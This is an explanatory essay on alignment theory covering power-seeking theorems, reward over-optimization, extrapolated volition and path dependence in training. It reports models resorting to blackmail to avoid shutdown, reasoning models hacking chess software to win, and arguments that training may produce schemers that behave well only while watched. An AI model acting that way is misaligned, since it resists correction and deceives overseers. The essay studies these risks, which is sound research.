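The philosopher Dmitri Gallow's paper *Instrumental Divergence* partly supports both sides. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But Gallow argues that disempowering people could remove options, since it might leave the agent fewer others to interact with. He adds that preferring to keep an option available isn't the same as preferring to make it as secure as possible. The theorem also has a reassuring application, since Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal robot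 crossing a room would tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves it fewer options.

Thorstad doubts that advanced models will have goals bad enough to outweigh such considerations, and gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research on a cure for cancer. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is some evidence that it understands the problem, but weak evidence about what it would do. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites controlled experiments in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown. Those experiments are more direct evidence about trained models than a theorem about optimal policies, though they used constructed scenarios and don't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

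### What a trained policy inherits

In an online exchange with Turner, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. His example was the optimal policy for human reproduction, which would presumably require the best possible arrangement of neurons. A person who had it might be born knowing enormous amounts, and Ngo argued that people can learn nothing useful about human behavior from imagining such a person.

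Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. He argued that anyone who thinks a design is unsafe at the optimum but safe along realistic training paths should have a strong explanation for the difference. He admitted that the proofs cover tabular algorithms, which store a separate entry for each situation and which nobody uses for serious work. Ngo answered that almost none of the interesting proofs carry over to neural networks. He compared an optimal tabular policy to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases.

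Turner's better argument doesn't assume an optimal policy. Even people can see that most goals go better if the agent stays switched on, so a very capable agent should see it too. Ngo replied that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward functions in the theorem. For example, training might be good at producing agents that follow rules and bad at producing agents that plan for outcomes. The rule-following agents could earn high reward under almost any reward function without ever seeking power.

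Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that ignoring him had been a serious error. In a note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in May 2023, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of the role of reward, which a model may never observe during training. Turner still thought the theorems were informative about goals that an agent represents internally and uses for planning. The theorems don't establish which goals, if any, a given training run produces.

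### Dropping the assumption of optimality

By then Turner had worked on a version that doesn't require optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces behaviour. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever a setting leads to the first set, some rearrangement of that setting leads to the second. If there are always n such rearrangements, and no two starting settings can be rearranged into the same new setting, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. In the candy game n is 2, because the reward for candy can be swapped with the reward for chocolate or for the hug.

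This covers agents that are far from optimal, including one that picks an outcome at random and one that learns by trial and error which action gives the most reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, an older learning algorithm, can't find the way out of the first room, so changing the value of the game's items never makes it leave. A better explorer might be able to reach a sword a few rooms away. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping their values will make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect stronger training methods to be more retargetable, and speculate that good enough methods will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

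They also conjecture that if, as training time goes to infinity, a procedure approaches one with a power-seeking tendency, it will already have the tendency after some finite time. Even if this is true, the result is asymptotic, so a real training run might end before the tendency appears.

Turner and Tadepalli list cases that their results don't cover or that shouldn't worry us, such as an AI whose goals match human interests and one that can't be retargeted. The first exception is large, because developers don't choose settings at random, and a theorem about most settings doesn't show which one they will choose. But if developers can point a training method at many different tasks, they can also point it at the wrong one by mistake.

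Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the counting argument to trained agents. They assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that an agent offered a choice about shutdown in a new situation will probably avoid it. For example, suppose developers train a delivery robot in a building where nobody ever switches it off. Training constrains how the robot values corridors and parcels, but not how it values being switched off. If that value could equally well be anything, the counting argument from the candy game applies again.

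But training may not be equally likely to produce each of the remaining possibilities. As Maier and colleagues note, vastly more functions fit a finite set of training examples than give the best answers on new ones. If training were equally likely to produce any function that fit, neural networks would almost never generalize, yet they often do well on new inputs that resemble their training data. Training is evidently much more likely to produce some functions than others. The same may be true of goals, and counting them can't show which are more likely. The theorems are therefore a reason to test how trained models respond to shutdown, but they don't give a probability that any particular model will resist it.

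### An objective that leaves something out

Even if training did produce an optimal policy for the stated reward, that policy could be harmful if the reward omitted something people care about. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people value several features of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. They give conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete objective indefinitely makes people's total utility arbitrarily low.

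A small example shows why the conditions matter. Suppose a company has ten hours a week to spend on a product's speed and safety, and spends two on each. An agent rewarded only for hours spent on speed will start by moving the six spare hours to speed, which makes the product better. After that, it can improve its score only by taking hours from safety. The table compares two ways people might value *a* hours on speed and *b* hours on safety.

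| Hours on speed, safety | Agent's score | People's utility if it is ln a + ln b | People's utility if it is √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 2.83 |
| 8, 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 9.9, 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.999, 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.61 | 3.19 |
| Limit: 10, 0 | 10 | −∞ | 3.16 |

With logarithms, people lose without limit as work on safety disappears. With square roots, they end up better off than at the start, though worse off than at the best point along the way. The incomplete objective and the agent's behaviour are identical in both cases, so whether perfect optimization is a catastrophe depends on how badly people need what the objective omits.

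Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that people can do better if they update the objective as the agent works. In the example, once the spare hours ran out, a manager who noticed that safety was about to suffer could add it to the objective before any harm occurred. The theorem about indefinite optimization doesn't apply to an objective that people keep correcting.

### A curve for over-optimization

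The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models. Their models were much weaker than today's, but the curve they found is still a useful example of how moderate optimization can give good results even when optimization in the limit gives bad ones.

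The researchers used one large reward model, a network that scores answers, as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and used these as proxies. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The researchers then checked how the large reward model scored the chosen answer, and fitted the results with the formula

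True reward = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n selection equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to its starting value of zero at d = 10.

| Answers per question (n) | d | True reward |
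|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 2.30 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.50 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

With these constants, nobody could generate enough answers to do any harm by selection. But if β were 0.5, the peak would come at about six answers, and the whole gain would disappear by about 147. Both curves fall forever past their peak, but only in the second case would the fall be a common problem in practice. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than selection can, because it changes the parameters instead of choosing among answers the model already gives.

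The formula shouldn't be taken literally at the extreme. It falls to minus infinity as d grows, but the true reward can't if the model can write only finitely many answers. With enough attempts, best-of-n selection returns the answer with the highest proxy score, so the true reward settles at the value of that answer. The curve describes the measured range and is weak evidence about the limit.

More recent models can also satisfy an objective as written in ways its author didn't want. Maier and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. The experiment didn't vary the amount of optimization, so we can't use it to check whether the 2022 curve still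 holds.

### Rare errors and sudden failures

Recent theory gives reason to expect less gradual failures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang in 2024, and Majka and El-Mhamdi in 2025, studied how the relationship between a proxy and the true goal changes among the options with the highest proxy scores. As Maier and colleagues explain, the outcome depends largely on the discrepancy, the proxy's score minus the true value. If extremely good options are more common than extremely large discrepancies, optimizing the proxy keeps helping. If large discrepancies are somewhat more common, further optimization becomes useless. If they are much more common, it does harm, and in some cases the expected true value falls without limit.

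Suppose a proxy scores most answers accurately on a scale from 0 to 10, but one answer in 10,000 contains a glitch that makes it worthless and earns it a score of 1,000. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten answers almost always yields a good one, because the chance that any of them has the glitch is about 0.1 percent. With 1,000 answers the chance is about 10 percent, and with 100,000 the chosen answer is practically certain to be worthless. Someone who tested the system with up to 100 answers would see steady improvement and might never encounter the glitch.

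Maier and colleagues regard the harmful case as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complex and a proxy can misrepresent them in many ways. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, so this view is a judgement about which family real systems resemble. It seems reasonable for open-ended tasks with a crude proxy, but less convincing where the proxy is close to the goal, as when a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof.

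Their account of training also complicates the argument. They divide the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three errors: the network can't represent the ideal function exactly, the training data are finite, and the training algorithm doesn't find the best parameters. They conclude that no trained model fully satisfies its objective. Even a perfect objective therefore wouldn't produce a perfectly safe model. But a model trained on a bad objective will also fall short of the worst that perfect optimization could do. Incomplete optimization therefore gives some protection, and developers can choose to leave it incomplete.

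### Stopping early

On a curve like the one from 2022, stopping early sacrifices little true reward. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, stopping at d = 4 instead of d = 5 gives a true reward of 2.4 instead of 2.5. A developer could also estimate the peak before reaching it. If the true reward is 0.9 at d = 1 and 1.6 at d = 2, the formula gives these same constants and predicts the peak at d = 5. A small measurement error would do little harm. If the reward at d = 2 were measured as 1.65, the predicted peak would be d = 6.5, and stopping there would still give a true reward of about 2.3.

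Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. The two remedies they propose are to limit what the model can represent and to stop optimization early "to leave a safety margin". The second remedy is in tension with their argument, because someone who has no idea where the breaking point is can't know whether a margin is large enough, or whether it gives up most of the benefit for no reason.

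The disagreement gets smaller once we separate predicting the breaking point from noticing it. Developers don't need a formula for the true goal to notice that a model's answers are getting worse. They can save checkpoints during training, have people judge a sample of answers from each, and go back to an earlier checkpoint when quality falls. This could also help with misalignment that appears late in fine-tuning. The method works if the decline is gradual, people can recognize it, and the harm done in the meantime is reversible.

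It works less well for the glitch, which a small sample would probably miss. It would also fail against a model that behaved well only while people were checking. The judges' ratings are also a proxy, which further training could exploit. In those cases, Maier and colleagues are right that developers can't identify a safe stopping point from the past record. They would need some other reason to stop, such as a limit on how much harm the model could do if it had already passed the breaking point.

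## Extrapolated volition: whether idealized reflection converges

We need some idea of the goal a proxy misses before we can call the proxy flawed, but nobody can write that goal down for human values. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes defining it indirectly, as what people would want after they had learned more and reflected further under ideal conditions. The proposal relies on such reflection reaching a definite result. There are good reasons to expect reflection to rule out some values, but few to expect it to settle all of one person's values or to give everyone the same ones.

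### From a decision to a volition

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Most questions are harder. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks him what program a very powerful AI should run. He would need years of education to answer, and in those years he could become any of many different people, who would write different programs. But the present Fred still has wishes that bear on the question. For example, he wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system is.

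Yudkowsky asks what people would want under four main conditions.

| If we… | What the condition adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| knew more | Correct beliefs about the facts | Fred learns which box holds the diamond |
| thought faster | More time and intelligence | After another week's thought, someone sees a simpler way to reach a banana |
| were more the people we wished we were | A person's wishes about their own character | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing |
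| had grown up farther together | People's influence on one another | Nobody does all their reflecting alone in a padded cell |

The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and act on them where they agree strongly enough. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent.

Yudkowsky names three ways that extrapolation can fail to give a usable answer. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree with it, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

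An extrapolated wish can have a lot of spread (it could turn out in different ways) but little distance (the person can already understand it). For example, someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and in Salt Lake City understands both wishes perfectly well. The reverse is also possible, since everyone's distant future selves might agree on something that nobody alive can understand.

### Ideal advisors and reflective equilibrium

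Philosophers had developed similar ideas to explain what is good for a person, since people often want things that turn out badly for them. In Peter Railton's theory, something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it (summarized in Shemmer, 2011, *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*). The fully informed self acts as an advisor. For example, it doesn't need a map, but it would want me to carry one because I don't know the way.

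Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a related account of reasons for action, on which I have reason to do what a fully rational version of me would want me to do in my actual circumstances. Smith also held that all fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given circumstances, which Railton's theory doesn't require.

John Rawls's reflective equilibrium starts from the judgements a person already makes. The person looks for general principles that fit these judgements, revises whichever seems less secure when the two conflict, and continues until they match. Rawls set aside the question of whether two people who did this would end up with the same principles.

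People who discuss such theories often run together four separate claims.

| Claim | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| A person's reflection comes to an end | New arguments keep changing the person's mind |
| It has only one possible end for that person | The end depends on what they happened to read first |
| Different people reach the same end | Each person settles permanently on different values |
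| The end has authority over the actual person | The person learns where they would end up and has no reason to care |

Railton's theory requires all of these except agreement between people, and Smith's requires all of them. Yudkowsky's proposal requires people to agree only on the questions the AI is to act on. However, agreement doesn't establish authority. For example, a drug that gave everyone identical values would make them agree, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to take it.

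### Two arguments in two orders

Suppose someone gives the welfare of farm animals a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it counts as much as human welfare. One argument moves the weight halfway to 1, and another moves it halfway to 0. A person who starts at 0.5 and hears the argument for animals first goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. In the other order, the same person goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. If they would vote for a ban on factory farming only with a weight above 0.5, their vote depends on which argument they hear first.

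Repeating the arguments doesn't settle the answer. If they alternate forever, starting with the one for animals, the weight goes to 0.75, 0.375, 0.688, 0.344, 0.672, 0.336 and so on. It approaches a cycle between a high value x = 2/3 and a low value y = 1/3, which solve x = (y + 1)/2 and y = x/2. The person supports the ban after every argument for animals and opposes it after every argument against, so their answer depends on when they stop, however long they reflect.

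| How the person hears the arguments | Result, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Once each, the one for animals first | 0.375 |
| Once each, the one for animals second | 0.625 |
| Alternating forever | A cycle between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| Alternating, with half the force in each new round | Settles near 0.43 or 0.57, depending on which came first |
| In an order set by coin flips | Never settles, and in the long run is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 |
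| Both at once, moving to the average of the two results | 0.5 |

The example also shows that two people can agree ever more closely without either of them settling on a view. Each argument halves the gap between any two people who hear it. If one person starts at 0, another starts at 1, and both hear the same arguments in the same order, they will be less than a millionth apart after 20 arguments. But if the arguments keep alternating, neither person ever settles.

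A sensible person would notice the cycle and change their method, perhaps by considering both arguments together. But each method in the table gives a different answer, so the choice of method partly decides the result. An endless cycle is also less realistic than a lasting effect of order, because people rarely respond to a familiar argument with the same force every time. The size of order effects is an empirical question, both in real moral reflection and in neural network training.

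### Whether anyone could be fully informed

One way to avoid order effects would be to skip the process of reflection and define the endpoint directly, as the view of someone who knows everything relevant. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. In one of Sobel's examples, an advisor has to compare a person's possible first kisses, and so needs to know what each would be like. But after experiencing one, the advisor can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone. Erasing the advisor's memory after each kiss would avoid this, but the advisor would then have to recall all the kisses at once to compare them, and remembering a hundred first kisses is different from having only one to remember.

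Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains that choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because neither flavour changes the taster's preferences. It is harder to choose between becoming someone who notices other people's feelings and becoming someone who stubbornly ignores them, because each life develops some sensibilities and stifles others. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no settled personality from which to prefer either.

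Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an advisor is hard to imagine but doesn't prove it impossible. Norlin also points out that the objection applies only to theories that require the advisor to know everything about the options. Rosati might accept a theory in which the advisor needs to know only what the actual person is capable of knowing. This second reply seems better, but it gives up the limit case by replacing a perfectly informed person with a somewhat better informed one. It also makes the answer depend on the person's present capacities, which education could change.

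Yudkowsky's procedure could in principle simulate many copies of a person, each living a different life, which would supply the experience a single advisor can't have. But each copy would judge by the tastes it got from its own life, so the procedure would still need a rule for combining their verdicts.

### Choices hidden in the procedure

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that the problem remains even if full information is possible. People have conflicting values, and the facts alone don't tell them which to give up. To resolve these conflicts with an idealizing procedure, someone must decide how to weigh simple principles against intuitions about cases, or whether a calm state of mind counts for more than a passionate one. In physics, we can prefer methods that have led to true theories, but if idealized reflection is what makes something valuable, there is no independent truth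 about value to test the methods against.

Carlsmith considers letting a person's present attitudes determine the reflection procedure. But people can be as undecided about how to reflect as about anything else. This approach would also protect their views on reflection from criticism. Yet someone who learns that their favourite method would lead them to abandon something they cherish may reasonably conclude that the method is wrong.

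The alternative is to use the procedure that the person would choose after idealization. This is circular, and too many procedures pass the test. Someone who brainwashed a person into caring only about paperclips could also make them grateful for it, so they would approve of the procedure afterwards.

One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it would regard it as insightful. The values the altruist ends up with depend on whether idealized reflection includes reading the novel, and neither the altruist nor the future egoist can judge neutrally whether it should.

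Limits on the reflection look equally arbitrary. If my values are whatever ten copies of me would conclude after a thousand years, we can ask why we shouldn't use a hundred copies or a billion years instead. Removing the limits avoids that choice, but then there may be no answer, as with the weight that never settles.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this objection. In his proposal, people's extrapolated wishes would also cover how to do the extrapolating, and could replace the original procedure. He accepted that the programmers need a workable procedure to start from, and that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He was content with any final procedure that produced a good world to live in. That is reasonable if people today would find all the final procedures acceptable. His position doesn't require a single right answer, but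 it assumes that every answer would be good enough, which also needs support.

### Whether different people would agree

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues against expecting wide moral agreement even if people had superintelligent advisors and could reflect for the equivalent of millions of years. The advisors could correct mistakes of fact and logic, which may cause much of today's moral disagreement, but Forethought expects large disagreements to remain.

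According to Forethought, present agreement is weak evidence that people's views would converge on reflection, because people have done so little reflecting. If two people start together and each walk ten metres, they will still be close, whichever directions they take. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

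This comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. In the farm animal example, each argument pulls everyone toward the same point, so people who hear the same arguments in the same order converge. Whether reflection brings people together therefore depends on whether moral arguments act more like independent steps or shared pulls. The walking comparison can't settle this, but Forethought also has reasons to doubt that the pulls are strong and precise enough to make people converge.

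People with very different values now agree on health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may weaken once everyone has plenty of both and can pursue what they value for its own sake. Even two people who both came to believe that only happiness matters could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought calls such open questions free parameters, and sees no reason why people with different starting intuitions would answer them the same way. The way each person reflects also has free parameters, such as how far they are willing to move from their starting values.

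Forethought argues that liberal values may have spread over the past few centuries for reasons other than reflection leading people to the same values. The causes could include the demands of an industrial economy or pressure to conform in a world of international trade, and these may not last. People today were also shaped by this trend, so it isn't surprising that they approve of the result.

Forethought sets a high standard for agreement because a companion essay argued that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. People who agree on almost everything may still fall short of that standard. But people who disagree about the best future can sometimes trade. For example, those with conventional values might take the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, take the other reachable galaxies. Each group could then regard the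 result as nearly ideal. Forethought warns that bargaining also creates opportunities for threats, which could destroy much of the gain.

A comment in the online discussion *CEV* raises the further difficulty of whether to combine people's wishes before or after extrapolating them. Suppose reflection pushes any weight above 0.5 to 1 and any below it to 0, and three people start at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Extrapolating first gives 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.67. Averaging first gives 0.43, which reflection pushes to 0. Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up together mixes the two operations, so the result could depend on how the programmers schedule them.

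### Why the endpoint should matter to anyone

Even if your reflection does have a single endpoint, you might ask why you should care about it. Rosati's other objection was that an advisor may differ from the actual person in exactly the respects that matter. In the example Norlin reports, someone freely points out their friends' faults. The advisor needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, and may then want the person to stop. But a person with no empathy may be as unmoved by this as a chocolate-hater would be if a chocolate-obsessed version of themselves recommended black bottom pie.

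Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motivations include their ideals about what kind of person to be, so someone who lacks empathy but wishes they had it has a reason to listen to an empathetic advisor. This doesn't help with someone who is content to be unsympathetic. Giving the advisor authority only over people who already want its guidance is a large concession.

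David Enoch (2005) asked why anyone who thinks our desires determine what is good for us should idealize those desires. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that we can still be wrong about what each option would be like, and a desire that rests on a false picture of an option isn't really a desire for that option. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester might vary the order of the flavours and have the person rinse their mouth between them, without assuming beforehand which flavour is the right answer.

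Sobel's answer gives good support to Yudkowsky's first condition, that people know more, but less to the others, because making someone a better person or far more intelligent changes who is judging as well as how accurately they see the options. The ice cream test also has an advantage over moral reflection, because a taster can clear their palate between flavours, whereas nobody can forget one argument before hearing the next.

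The problem gets worse the more the idealized self differs from the actual one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends filling the world with intricate patterns of reflected light and can't explain why. Carlsmith could instead choose a world of happy puppies, whose appeal he understands. He would prefer the light if he became the other being, but that doesn't settle what he should do now. One way to limit the problem is Shemmer's condition that an advisor can reasonably want someone to want something only if that person could acquire the desire rationally. This limits the advice to what the advisor could reliably convey to that person.

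If there were an independent moral truth, reflection could discover what is valuable instead of determining it. Forethought thinks this would make agreement more likely, but also that the truth might seem alien to most people. Even in this best case for agreement, people might learn the truth and not act on it, or avoid learning it because they didn't want to change.

### What a finite reflection can claim

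Nobody will ever complete an ideal reflection, so people have to draw conclusions from a limited amount of it. One way is to accept only the conclusions that every reasonable procedure reaches. In the farm animal example, hearing each argument once gives a weight of 0.375 or 0.625, depending on the order. The person can conclude that the weight should be above 0.3, but they can't tell whether it should be above 0.5. If a weight above 0.3 is enough to justify a law against the cruellest farming methods, they can support the law before finishing their reflection.

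Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, would have the AI act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, even if they disagree about much else. Carlsmith allows for similar agreement among one person's possible idealized selves. His own may differ widely, but it seems unlikely that many of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake by almost any version of his standards.

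Someone still has to decide which procedures are reasonable. Adding a procedure can remove conclusions from the shared set but never add any. If we allow coin flips to choose the order of the arguments forever, the set no longer contains any limit on the weight between 0 and 1. But people need to settle a dispute about a procedure only when including it would change the decision they face.

We can also test whether a conclusion reached by reflection depends on the order of the arguments. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to try. But if a simulated person reached the same conclusion in 300 orders chosen at random, we could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all orders would reverse it. This test doesn't require reflection to have a limit. But it covers only those ten arguments, and an eleventh could change the conclusion in every order. With real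 people, researchers could give different groups the arguments in different orders, which would measure the average effect of order but not its effect on any one person.

Another test is whether a person who has reached a conclusion can still change their mind. At a weight of 0.375, hearing the argument for animals again would move the person to 0.69, so they are still open to it. If another argument persuaded them to stop listening to arguments, their reflection would end with the weight wherever it happened to be. A person whom no opposing argument can move may have found a decisive reason or may have lost the ability to respond to reasons, and they may find it hard to tell which. Reflection that people can reopen is safer than reflection that ends early and permanently.

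Reversibility matters for actions too. Yudkowsky argued that extrapolated wishes should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. An 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today. But it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where the extrapolation has a lot of spread, he wanted the AI to leave options open. Later in the same essay, he took out of the starting procedure his rules about how much agreement an action needs, because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

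Yudkowsky also considered appointing a Last Judge, one person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. Such a judge might catch a disaster, but might also reject an improvement. He notes that most Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000. If people can revisit a rejection, a mistaken one causes only a delay, while a mistaken approval may be permanent. But delay can also have irreversible effects. A species may go extinct if people put off protecting it until they agree on how much it matters.

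## Path dependence: whether the end of training can be predicted without the route

The order in which people hear moral arguments can change the conclusions they reach, and the order in which a neural network sees its training data may matter in a similar way. Path dependence is how much a trained model depends on the order and details of its training, beyond the final objective. If it is low, anyone who knows the objective and the data can predict the finished model without knowing what happened during training. In experiments, some training recipes have removed nearly every trace of one difference in how networks started, while other differences in training history have lasted as long as anyone has measured them.

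### Two pictures of training

In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked how often training would produce a model that behaves well only to get through training and pursue other goals afterwards. Such a model acts just like an honest one during training, so which of the two emerges depends on the inductive bias of training, its tendency to produce some models rather than others that score equally well. In Hubinger's example, a network learning to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another could use either colour or shape. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but networks always learn colour.

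Hubinger describes two ways this bias might work. If path dependence is low, similar training runs all reach essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data, whatever happened early on. If it is high, similar runs can reach very different solutions, because what a network learns first affects what it can easily learn next.

There was evidence for both high and low path dependence. When researchers fine-tuned copies of BERT, an older language model, on the same data, some copies generalized very differently from others. Reinforcement learning can also succeed in one run and teach the model almost nothing in another with the same set-up. Evidence for low path dependence included grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic makes no progress for a long time and then settles on an exact method. Mingard and colleagues had also found that gradient descent, the usual training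 procedure, was about as likely to produce a given solution as randomly sampling weights that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but added that the truth could lie anywhere between the two.

If path dependence is high, the order in which a model learns things could decide whether it is honest. Hubinger expects a model to start with rough stand-ins for the intended goal. For example, an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. If training perfects the goal before the model understands that it is in training, pretending can't improve its score, so it stays honest. But the model may understand its training, including what its developers want, while its goal is still faulty. Training can then raise the score either by making the model aim at what its developers want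 or by making it pretend to. Hubinger thinks this second order is much more likely for complex goals, because improving a stand-in brings diminishing returns and most early gains come from learning about the world.

Even this account of the route relies on a limit case. Hubinger assumes enough adversarial training on situations that expose faulty goals that only models that fully understand what their developers want can score well. A real training run would stop sooner, perhaps with an agent that still tends to run to the right.

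### An urn that settles in a different place each time

Pólya's urn shows how a process can settle down without having a predictable endpoint. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw a ball at random, put it back, add another of the same colour, and repeat this forever.

The share of red balls converges with probability 1, and its limit is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After two draws, for example, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the chance of two blues is also 1/3, and that leaves 1/3 for one of each. The same holds for any number of draws: every possible number of reds is equally likely.

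Chance in the early draws determines the final share of red balls in a particular urn. If 7 of 10 balls are red, the next draw gives 8 reds out of 11 with probability 0.7 and 7 out of 11 with probability 0.3. The expected share after the draw is still 70 percent, so the best forecast of the final share is always the present share. For urns in which half the balls are red, the table shows how that forecast becomes more certain as balls are added, and how much one extra red ball would change it.

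| Balls in the urn | Typical error of the forecast (standard deviation) | Effect of adding one red ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 points | +17 points |
| 10 | 15 points | +4.5 points |
| 100 | 5 points | +0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | +0.05 points |

If each draw instead adds a ball of the opposite colour, the share of red always converges to one half, because a red majority makes the next addition more likely to be blue, and vice versa. An urn that starts with 90 red balls and 10 blue ones will have about 60 percent red on average when it holds 200 balls, and 50.4 percent when it holds 1,000. The first urn also converges, but we can't predict its endpoint without watching the draws. Proving that a training run converges would therefore not establish whether we can predict its endpoint without following the run.

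The low path dependence picture treats a trained network as a draw from a fixed distribution over all the networks that fit the data, with simpler ones more likely. This is a limit-case argument, exact only if training has run long enough, and moved the weights enough, to remove every trace of where it started. As with other claims about limits, applying it to a finite run requires knowing how fast training approaches the limit. For example, a prediction based on the limit of the opposite-colour urn would be wrong by 10 points at 200 balls.

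A distribution over endpoints can also be accurate across many runs but of little use for predicting a single one. In Pólya's urn, for example, the final share is equally likely to take any value, so we can't predict where a given urn will settle. The evidence from Mingard and colleagues has the same limit, because it concerns how often solutions appear and is compatible with two runs reaching different ones.

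### Counting possible schemers

A schemer is a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out an argument that training will tend to produce schemers. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since doing well in training would serve nearly all of them. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we know why training would avoid it. He admitted that this version was "not especially principled".

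Belrose and Pope (2024) argued in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the reasoning behind such arguments would also prove that neural networks can't generalize. This objection applies to Krakovna and Kramar's count of goals too. In Belrose and Pope's example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. The trained network still generalizes, even though networks can also represent functions that fail on new problems. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly and do no better than chance on new data. These networks often had weights close to those of networks that generalize well, but ordinary training avoids them.

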